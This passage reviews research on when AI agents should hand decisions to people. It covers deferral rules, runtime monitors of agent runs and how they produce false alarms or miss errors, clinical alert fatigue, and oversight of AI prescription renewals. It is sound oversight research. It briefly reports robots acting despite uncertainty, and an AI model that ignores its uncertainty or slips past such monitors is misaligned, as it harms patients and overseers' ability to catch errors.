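Even moderately accurate confidence estimates can be useful if the clinic has a sensible rule for acting on them. The simplest rule dates from 1970, when Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose the renewal agent has a probability e of choosing the wrong dose, a wrong dose costs C, and passing the decision to the clinician costs c. The expected cost is eC if the agent acts and c if it abstains, so it should act when

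e < c / C.

The agent should act when the chance of error is below c/C, where c is the cost of abstaining and C is the cost of an error. If an error costs 20 times as much as abstaining, the threshold is 5%, so the agent acts at 97% confidence and stops at 93%. Because the threshold depends only on the costs, the clinic should tolerate less risk for a blood thinner than for a moisturiser, even if the same agent handles both. Lin and colleagues extend the rule to a whole run, which the agent continues while its estimated chance of success is at least 1 − c/C.

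Like any fixed threshold, Chow's rule requires calibrated confidence. It also assigns the same penalty to every abstention, regardless of who takes over or how well they do.

### Whether the person would do better

Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues set out in 2018, takes the other person's accuracy into account. The agent hands over a case when its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the agent is wrong with probability e₁ and the person with probability e₂, it should ask when

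(e₁ − e₂) C > c.

Suppose again that an error carries a loss of 20 units and asking a loss of 1. For a recently licensed drug, the agent has a 30% chance of error, and the clinician, who has never prescribed it, has a 28% chance. Asking her would reduce the expected loss from errors by only 0.4 units, which is less than the loss from asking. For a familiar drug, the agent has a 10% chance of error and the clinician 1%, so asking would reduce the expected loss from errors by 1.8 units. The agent should therefore ask her about the familiar drug and not the new one, even though it is more confident about the familiar drug. It should ask a pharmacist about the new drug if one is available who would do much better.

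A developer can train the agent and its deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that some common training objectives based on confidence can miss the best combination of the two, even with unlimited data. They fixed this by making "defer" one of the answers the model can choose.

The clinician may also review the agent's proposal instead of making the decision from scratch. In another invented example, the chance of error is 10%, and a review costs 1 unit and catches 80% of errors. If an error costs C units, the expected gain from a review is 0.1 × 0.8 × C, so the review is worthwhile when C is above 12.5. The gain is only 0.4 if an error costs 5 units, perhaps because a refill arrives late, but 16 if it costs 200 units, perhaps because the patient ends up in hospital. The cost of an error also determines how much risk justifies a review: about 0.6% for an error that costs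 200 units, and 25% for one that costs 5.

### Whether stepping in would help

Two runs can have the same risk of failure and still call for different responses. Suppose an agent is handling two prescription renewals, each with an 80% chance of failing. In one, the agent doesn't know which tablets the patient means, and a short message would settle it. In the other, the patient needs a blood test before anyone can renew the drug, so handing the renewal to the clinician would take up her time, and she couldn't complete it today either.

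Intervention advantage captures this difference. It is the expected gain from intervening now compared with letting the agent continue:

Aᵢ(hₜ) = E[U | intervention i, hₜ] − E[U | continue, hₜ],

where U is the value of the outcome, including costs, and hₜ is the history so far. A risk threshold gives the best decisions only if the advantage rises with the risk.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, compared what happened when an agent continued, handed over to an expert or quit at the same point in a run. An ordinary log shows only the result of the action the agent took, so they replayed runs to that point and tried each option from there. They then trained a controller to predict the results from information available at that point, so that it wouldn't have to try each option during real use.

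An experiment in ALFWorld compared models that had the same inputs, architecture type and threshold procedure but learned to predict different things. Success was worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, before costs. When the model predicted failure, its decisions were worth an average of 0.51 less than the best available action. When it predicted the value of intervening, the shortfall was 0.09. Among the points with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the score didn't distinguish between them. Recalibration didn't help. In one test it reduced the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.46 to 0.006, but the decisions were no better because the cases stayed in the same order.

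Zhang and colleagues also tested the controller on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when the smaller agent handed off. A rule based on failure risk handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The controller trained on the results of intervening handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

These results come mostly from one game and from small agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer. The live test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from better decisions about when to quit. A clinic could send a random sample of renewals for review and compare their outcomes with the rest, since it can't replay a patient's renewal with and without a clinician.

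Intervening can also turn a success into a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. It distinguished failures from successes very well (AUROC 0.94). When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. Even the least harmful of four versions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to about 38% on HotpotQA questions.

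Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a small benefit. In the full test, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot had only about five successes per 50 tasks, so its estimate of d is rough.

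Under the formula, intervention is harder to justify when the agent usually succeeds. If 90% of renewals are already right, intervention helps only if the share of wrong renewals it corrects is more than nine times the share of right renewals it makes wrong. A clinician who catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct doses easily meets this condition, but automatic warnings to the agent might not.

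### Asking before it is too late

In steps 1 to 4 of the renewal, the agent only reads records and prepares a draft, so the clinician can still correct any mistake. After step 5, to correct a mistake she has to phone the pharmacy and hope that the patient hasn't collected the tablets. Handing over can therefore become much less useful after a single step, even if the agent's confidence doesn't change.

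Before that step, waiting can be useful. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that it has the right patient, and asking costs 1 unit. If reading the chart would settle the question half the time, waiting one step cuts the expected cost of asking to 0.5 and does no harm. If the next action would issue the prescription instead, and giving it to the wrong patient costs 200 units, going ahead has an expected cost of 0.3 × 200 = 60. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. At each step, the value of the agent's position is

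Vₜ = max(value of asking now, expected value of Vₜ₊₁ after one more step).

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats handovers in this way. A junior model keeps updating the probability that it will eventually succeed, and decides at each step whether to pass the task to a stronger model. It can base its updates on token entropy, a probe's output or any other score available at each step. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes only individual uncertain actions to a larger one, in game environments where a wrong move can be impossible to undo. With this approach, the renewal agent would get help with the dose and then carry on.

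These methods depend on the agent becoming uncertain before it does harm, but in the ALFWorld runs in the previous section, agents were usually still confident when they made their first mistake. A clinic can protect against this by deciding in advance which actions always need approval. It might let the agent read any chart and draft any renewal, but never issue a controlled drug without approval. Lin and colleagues call this capability gating and see it as a complement to checks at each step, since it can limit the worst harm when confidence estimates are inaccurate. The clinic has to keep the list short, though, because people may stop reading approval requests that arrive too often.

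### Asking, looking up or handing over

The agent can stop without giving up the task. It should ask the patient about an ambiguous request but look up a missing fact about a drug. It should hand the task over when it has the relevant information but the decision needs clinical judgement, or when neither a question nor a search is likely to resolve the doubt in time.

When the agent does ask, a good question is one whose answer would change what it does. One formal version chooses the question q with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about what the user wants:

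q* = arg max I(θ; A_q | hₜ),

where θ is the user's intention, A_q is the answer to question q, and I is mutual information, as in UProp. Suppose the patient is equally likely to mean either of two drugs, which gives an uncertainty of 0.69 nats. Asking for the name on the box removes all of it. Asking for the colour of the tablet removes only about 0.19 nats if she remembers it correctly 80% of the time. Asking when she takes the tablet removes nothing if she takes both drugs in the morning, however unsure the agent was about the time. The agent should ask only if the best question is worth more than the trouble of answering it.

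An agent may also fail to act on its uncertainty. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robots went ahead even though they couldn't see something properly or were unsure that an action was physically possible. A better confidence estimate wouldn't help such a system unless its developers also changed how it responds to uncertainty.

### False alarms over a long run

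Checking the agent at every step gives more chances to catch an error, but also more chances for a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and a run has 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a faultless run is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is usually lower if the checks tend to raise false alarms together, because the false alarms then cluster in fewer runs.

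One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each may raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, which keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at or below 5% even if the checks are dependent. But stricter checks miss more real errors, and the clinic has to know the maximum number of steps in advance. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which addresses the same problem in video, explains that ordinary statistical tests assume a fixed amount of data. Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result therefore causes too many false alarms.

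Sequential tests account for checking the evidence repeatedly by keeping a running measure of it, Mₜ, which starts at 1. After each step, Mₜ is the probability of the scores so far in a run that will fail, divided by their probability in a run that will succeed. Suppose a checker marks 60% of steps as weak in failing runs and 20% in successful ones, independently at each step. Each weak step then multiplies Mₜ by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each other step multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

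In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the total does not tend to rise. This makes it an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α, however long the run lasts. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the clinic raises the alarm when the total reaches 20. Three weak steps in a row are enough, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the same ratio but adds a lower limit, so it can also stop early and conclude that the run is fine.

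Limiting false alarms makes short runs hard to monitor. In this example, the test would catch only about 37% of failing runs within five steps, the length of the renewal. The limit also applies only to successful runs, so it doesn't give the share of warnings that are correct, which the next section covers.

Real checkers don't come with known probabilities. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, estimate the ratio from past runs by training a simple classifier at each step to predict success from all the scores so far. Since an estimated ratio no longer satisfies Ville's inequality exactly, they set the threshold from separate past runs:

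1. Take the runs that succeeded.
2. Record the highest value that the ratio reached in each one.
3. Choose a threshold that few of these values exceed, with a margin for the limited number of runs.

Using the highest value accounts for the checks at every step, because a false alarm at any step makes the whole run a false alarm. For a 5% limit, with the safety margin used in the experiments, the method needs at least 116 successful runs for this stage alone, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

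Sadhuka and colleagues report these results on HotpotQA for a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's score, with a threshold at each step | 60% | 84% |
| Checker's score, with a threshold set from whole runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The first method exceeds the limit on false alarms. The second stays within it but misses most failures, while E-valuator stays within it and catches most of them. However, few clinics would accept as many false alarms as this limit allows, and a stricter limit would catch fewer failures. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early with E-valuator reduced the generated text by 16% but also lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

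As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the past runs used to set the threshold. If a clinician corrects the agent at step 3 and lets it continue, for example, the later scores come from a kind of run that wasn't in the calibration data, and the guarantee may no longer hold. The limit on false alarms is also an average, so they may still be common for patients with complicated charts.

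### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a full system for deciding when a robot should ask a person. A language model proposes four possible next actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction then keeps the options that are plausible enough. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, if a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, the robot can ask which one the person means.

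For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. They score each past sequence by the lowest probability the model assigned to the correct action at any step, and set a single threshold from these scores. With a target of 75%, the sets contain the correct action at every step in at least 75% of new tasks. This works even though each step depends on the ones before it, because the person's answers keep the robot on the correct path.

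In 50 trials, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to preferences that the model only partly knew. It succeeded in 74% of trials, close to the target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method, adjusted to the same rate of correct plans, asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. KnowNo asked less often, but someone still had to be available almost all the time.

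With a worse language model, the robot has to ask for help more often to maintain the guaranteed success rate, which takes more of the person's time. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2. In a test without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 also met the target for correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases.

The guarantee also assumes that the person always picks the right option and that the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right but only 76% of tasks succeeded. The renewal agent could likewise fail because of a database error, or because a clinician picks the wrong dose from a list of two.

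### Setting the threshold from a budget

A clinic may find it easier to say how many renewals its clinician can check in a day than to say how bad each error would be. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar limit, but its system hands tasks to a stronger agent instead of a person. A small open model operates a computer, and Claude Opus 5 takes over when the small model's internal states look more like those from its past failures than its past successes.

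The system checks whether to hand the task to a person once before it starts and again after every action. Suppose it can hand over at most 40% of tasks, and the developers want half of those handovers to happen at the start. The system then hands over 20% of all tasks at the first check and must hand over (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 25% of the remaining tasks at later checks. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for the later checks by recording the highest score in each past run and choosing the value that 25% of these scores exceed. A threshold based on the scores of individual steps would lead to too many handovers, because a single high score anywhere in a run is enough to trigger one.

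This approach needs scores that rank tasks well, but the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. The results below are for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. Random handover sends about the same share of tasks to Opus.

| Small model | Tasks handed over | Success alone | Success with random handover | Success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
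| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37% | 62% | 74% |
| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 45% | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 52% | 63% | 70% |

Using Opus for everything gave a success rate of 73% at $0.51 per task. LEASH with Qwen3.5 matched that success rate at $0.41 per task, partly because the small model keeps monitoring after the handover and sometimes makes Opus reconsider an action. Without that feature, the success rate was 68%, better than random handover but below Opus alone.

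These gains came from a weak signal, with an AUROC during the task of only 0.61 for Nemotron-3 and 0.58 for Qwen3.8. The timing of handovers also mattered. On the tasks that LEASH handed over most often, the success rate was 65% and the cost was 15% lower than when Wang and colleagues shuffled the moments of handover, which gave a success rate of 60%.

A fixed budget can fail when an unusually difficult group of patients arrives, because the scores rise and the agent hands over more cases than the clinician has time for. If the clinic raises the threshold to compensate, more errors get through. Xia and colleagues note that a score used to control a system needs stable thresholds, while a score used only to sort cases for inspection mainly needs to rank them usefully. The LEASH score also measures the risk of failure, not the benefit of handing over. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it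 could choose badly when the strong agent struggles with the same tasks as the weak one.

### How many medical cases to refer

In medicine, the most direct evidence on when a system should ask a person concerns single images, not agents that take many steps. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that classifies ovarian tumours from ultrasound and refers the cases it is unsure about to a doctor. The study used 17,119 images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors, half of them with more than five years' experience, assessed the examinations, and tissue analysis provided the correct diagnosis.

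The combined system did better than either the doctors or the AI alone. Referring more than an optimal share of cases lowered its performance. An invented example with 100 cases shows how this can happen.

| Cases | AI correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 where the AI is least confident | 60% | 85% |
| 30 in the middle | 90% | 86% |
| 50 where it is most confident | 97% | 88% |

With no referrals, the system gets 87.5 cases right on average. Referring the 20 least confident cases raises this to 92.5. Referring the middle group as well lowers it to 91.3, and referring every case lowers it to 86.8. A referral helps only if the doctor is more accurate than the AI on that case. This is the learning-to-defer condition with no penalty for asking. If there is a penalty for using the doctor's time, the best share of cases to refer is smaller still.

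The best threshold didn't always carry over to a new setting. On new cases from the same hospitals, the threshold Konuk and colleagues chose on earlier cases was close to the best one. At hospitals the AI had not seen in training, that threshold led to too few referrals, although the combined system still did better than either the doctors or the AI alone. The problem was smaller with unfamiliar ultrasound machines. Konuk and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a small number of local cases, assessed by doctors whose skills are similar to those of the doctors who will use the system.

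One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that the design lets the AI make the final decision whenever it is confident, whereas in cancer care a physician makes that decision and uses the AI as a tool. The doctors also gave their answers independently of the AI. A clinician who sees the agent's proposed dose and confidence before deciding may do better or worse than she would alone, which would change the best share of cases to refer.

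## Why calibrated confidence may not give clinicians a usable warning

Even with a sensible threshold, most of the warnings a clinician sees can be false. In another invented example, the renewal agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. A warning system flags 16 of the 20 errors (80%), but also 98 of the 980 correct actions (10%). Only 16 of its 114 warnings (14%) are therefore true.

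That 14% is the positive predictive value (PPV) of the warnings, the share that point to a real error. If π is the share of actions that are wrong, s the share of errors that the system catches, and f the share of correct actions that it flags, then

PPV = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Correct actions outnumber errors by 49 to 1 here, so a modest false-alarm rate is enough to bury the true warnings.

### Calibrated, and usually a false alarm

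The agent in this example can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it states 86% confidence for the 114 flagged actions and 99.5% for the other 886. Both figures match how often those actions are right (98 of 114 and 882 of 886). Its AUROC is 0.85, better than most of the results for real agents described earlier. But a clinician who checks the flagged actions still finds nothing wrong about six times out of seven.

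A stricter threshold doesn't help. If the clinic wants every warning to have at least an even chance of being right, a calibrated agent should warn only when its confidence is 50% or lower. This agent's confidence never falls below 86%, so the clinic would get no warnings and all 20 errors would go through. To raise the PPV without losing the true warnings, the clinic needs an estimator that can separate the 16 errors from the 98 correct actions flagged with them, which recalibration can't do.

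The table varies the example. The system catches 80% of errors in every row.

| Actions that are wrong | Correct actions flagged | Warnings per 1,000 actions | True warnings | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| 2% | 2% | 36 | 16 | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 170 | 80 | 47% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 104 | 4 | 4% |

The last row shows that warnings can become less useful as the agent becomes safer. If a developer cuts the error rate to 0.5% without changing the warning system, the clinician gets almost as many warnings as before, but only four of them are true.

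Warnings can be useful even when their PPV is low. By the rules in the previous section, seven checks may be justified if they stop one dangerous dose. But 1,000 actions are 200 five-step renewals, so she would get more than one warning for every two renewals. At two minutes each, the 114 checks would take almost four hours, or about 14 minutes per error found, assuming she checks every warning equally carefully.

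### Sepsis alerts and overridden alerts

Hospitals have years of experience with alarms like these, from software much simpler than an agent. Many of these alarms are for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model made by Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model would have raised an alert in 18% of the stays, yet it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis (the PPV), so staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each one with sepsis. Epic later revised the model, so these figures describe the older version.

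When most alerts are false or irrelevant, clinicians start to dismiss them without much thought, which is known as alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts don't apply to the patient, so an override can be the right decision, and the rate alone doesn't show how much harm overrides do. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) found a more direct sign of fatigue. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit.

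In the renewal example, if the clinician properly reads only half of the warnings, a system that catches 16 errors in testing stops about eight in practice. Adding warnings to catch the four errors it misses in testing could then leave more errors uncorrected overall.

### What a confidence figure leaves out

Calibration doesn't measure timing, so an agent that reports low confidence in the dose just after sending the prescription can be as well calibrated as one that reports it just before.

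A single confidence figure also doesn't show why the system is uncertain, and the clinician can take longer to find the cause than to resolve it. Some medical software doesn't report uncertainty. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians at a Belgian university hospital for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, and one radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". That is one person's experience, but products that return only a finding do have this gap.

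An agent that is calibrated overall can also be overconfident for some groups of patients. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in each of 1,000 doses, one per patient, and is right for 97% of the 900 patients with healthy kidneys and 77% of the 100 with kidney disease. That makes 873 + 77 = 950 correct doses, so the agent is calibrated overall. But a patient with kidney disease has a 23% chance of getting a wrong dose, not the 5% implied by the agent's stated confidence. To discover this, the clinic would have to test calibration separately in each group, and small groups may not have enough cases.

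### Turning agreement into a graded signal

Radiology provides a fuller test of a warning about an AI system's errors. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used their Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM) to monitor a commercial product that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product, which gives a yes-or-no output and no access to its internals. EMM monitors it from outside.

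1. Five other neural networks, trained on 18,370 scans from a public competition, each decide whether the scan shows a bleed.
2. The EMM counts how many of the five agree with the product.
3. It converts the count into increased, similar or decreased confidence in the product's answer.

Fang and colleagues set the cut-offs with advice from radiologists, using different ones for each of the product's two answers. If the product reports a bleed, confidence is increased when all five networks agree, similar when three or four agree, and decreased when two or fewer agree. If the product reports no bleed, confidence is decreased only when all five networks disagree. In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey describes a display that would show radiologists green, yellow or red. Each colour comes with a suggested response, which for red is to read the scan as usual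 without relying on the product.

On 2,919 scans, the results were as follows.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 9% of the scans with full agreement and 35% of the others, so agreement is informative. But almost a quarter of the product's errors (138 of 592) occurred on scans with full agreement, the most reassuring signal. In 117 of these cases, the product and all five networks missed a bleed. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. They also don't know whether the product's developer trained it on the same public scans, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

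The value of the red warnings depended on how common bleeds were. Bleed rates at the researchers' hospital were 35% among inpatients, 9% among outpatients and 7% in the emergency department, so they resampled their data to represent rates of 30%, 15% and 5%. The table shows the relative rise in the accuracy of each type of answer if a radiologist reviews every red case and always gets it right. The last column is an estimate based on the published counts and rates.

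| Product's answer | Scans with a bleed | Relative rise in accuracy | False alarms, as a share of all scans | Red warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | about 49% |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | about 69% |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | about 89% |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | about 68% |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | about 47% |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | about 21% |

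The two halves of the table move in opposite directions because the PPV depends on how often the product is wrong, not on how common the disease is. When bleeds are rare, more than half of the product's positive answers are wrong, so a warning about a positive answer is usually right. Almost all of its negative answers are correct, so most warnings about negative answers are false.

For the bottom row, if 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, the product reports no bleed on about 9,350 scans, including about 200 that do contain one. The EMM gives a red warning for only about 37 of those 200, and also for about 140 scans that the product read correctly.

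Fang and colleagues conclude that the warnings are worth their false alarms for all positive answers, but for negative ones only when 30% of scans show a bleed. This weighing is debatable because they compare a relative rise in accuracy with a share of all scans, and treat a missed bleed and an unnecessary second look as equally bad. A missed bleed can kill, so a radiologist might want the warnings even when four out of five are false. However, the assumption that radiologists correct every flagged error is generous, since the study didn't show the warnings to any radiologists.

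The most impressive result, the 38% rise, is a relative increase in the share of positive answers that are correct, from about 46% to 63%. Only about 7% of scans get a positive answer at that rate of bleeding, so accuracy over all scans rises by about one percentage point.

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that the EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race. They think the likely causes are that some groups had too few scans in the training data and that the training and test populations differed. A clinic that knew only the average PPV could therefore trust a green signal too much for some of its patients.

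### Grading warnings by severity

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, grades warnings by how much harm a problem could do as well as by how probable it is. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, which is built into the clinics' medical records software. The clinician makes the decisions and a language model (GPT-4o) checks them for mistakes, which is the reverse of the arrangement with the renewal agent. The designers faced the same question of when to interrupt the clinician.

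The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

- Green is a tick, which means no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up, which she has to acknowledge before she can continue. She may still leave her decision unchanged.

Penda reserves red for problems where harm is likely or would be severe, so a 5% chance of the wrong moisturiser could be yellow and a 5% chance of the wrong dose of a blood thinner could be red. The reason and the suggested action also supply much of what a percentage alone leaves out.

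Getting the timing right took several attempts. An earlier version waited for clinicians to press a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The designers then considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. They settled on checking each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved on to the next. Even then, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Heavy use also slowed the responses until engineers got the average below three seconds.

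The thresholds needed adjusting too. At first, missing vital signs and missing details of the patient's history both triggered red alerts. The designers kept the rule for vital signs, such as temperature, because a diagnosis depends on them. They relaxed it for patient history because, although the alerts were often reasonable, acting on all of them would have required far longer notes than Penda's clinicians normally write. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check of the section the clinician was still writing, which could produce a chain of pop-ups. Penda also had to add the green tick, because without it clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming.

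### Did the graded warnings help?

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool over almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Independent physicians rated the records from a random sample of visits without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis and writing.

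The tool still interrupted often. The share of visits with at least one initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid the problems before the tool flagged them.

Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. After a month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts, even though Penda's reviewers considered the alerts generally sound. Their rate fell substantially after colleagues coached them and Penda showed them how they ranked against their peers. A warning system's effect therefore depends partly on training and management, which accuracy tests don't measure.

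In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if, for example, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or turned out to have a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a small improvement.

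Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the records higher when clinicians had the tool. Some of that improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care, because the tool prompts clinicians to write down more. The same doubt applies to the error reductions in the first study, where the raters also saw only the records.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 72% of the cases, the panel considered the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified.

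The 92% only approximates a PPV, because advice can be sound even when the clinician's own plan was also acceptable. Still, it suggests false alarms were not the main reason clinicians ignored the tool. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use may have weakened its effect on patients. A renewal service could have the same problem even if it solved false alarms.

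### What prescribers say they want

Neither of these designs shows the clinician whether an AI system is uncertain because the case is ambiguous or because the system lacks relevant knowledge. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs whether this difference matters to them. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

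The survey described two cases that an agent had handed off because its confidence was low. In the first, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour one, which is aleatoric uncertainty. In the second, the agent's training data contained few patients like this one, which is epistemic uncertainty. The survey didn't use either term. About 60% of respondents said the two cases called for fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would treat them the same way.

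| What the screen should show | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues argue that an agent should show no recommendation when it lacks relevant knowledge, because the recommendation would be unfounded and the clinician might follow it anyway. Respondents moved toward this view, but it didn't reach a majority. More than a third still wanted to see options for the unfamiliar patient, and some wrote that they wanted both the data and the options.

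In practice, the agent would also have to identify which kind of uncertainty it has, which is hard with a single model, and many cases involve both kinds. The agent could instead explain in plain words why it is uncertain and let the clinician choose whether to open the options.

Of the respondents, 67.4% chose the strongest answer available, that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a "calibrated confidence-based escalation mechanism". This is weaker support for calibration than it sounds, because the survey didn't explain what calibration means. It defined the mechanism only as one that stops the agent and sends the case to a clinician when confidence falls below a threshold, so respondents may only have wanted a way to hand over doubtful cases. They also rated an "uncalibrated" agent as less safe than one with no escalation at all, but the label may have put them off.

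Most of them also would not permit AI prescribing even if it had such a mechanism. In a separate question about agents that prescribe without a clinician's sign-off, support was 5% or lower for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them.

Respondents also disagreed about who should set the threshold. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, and no option won a majority. The choice matters because the threshold determines how many errors get through and how many false alarms people outside the company have to check.

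Most respondents came from one university hospital system, so the percentages may not hold for rural practices or independent clinics. People with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to reply. Above all, the survey measured preferences rather than decisions. A clinician who asks for competing options may still choose the first one listed. Only experiments with real or simulated cases can show whether a display improves clinicians' choices.

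### Utah's pilot and the rules on uncertainty

Utah is running a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI agent, like the one in these examples, processes prescription renewals for chronic conditions. According to LaRocco and colleagues, it covers 192 drugs. Under the plan announced in January 2026, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the agent handled that class alone, and the agent would pass cases to a doctor when it was uncertain.

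The initial review checks the agent's work without relying on its own confidence, but it is a small sample for detecting rare errors. Even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. After the review period, the clinic would depend much more on the agent to recognise its own doubtful cases.

Federal rules do little to fill this gap. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices with AI covers systems with different degrees of autonomy but assumes that a person interprets the output and makes the clinical decision. Guidance issued in January 2026 put software that acts autonomously under FDA regulation as a medical device. LaRocco and colleagues report that the agency had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service when they wrote.

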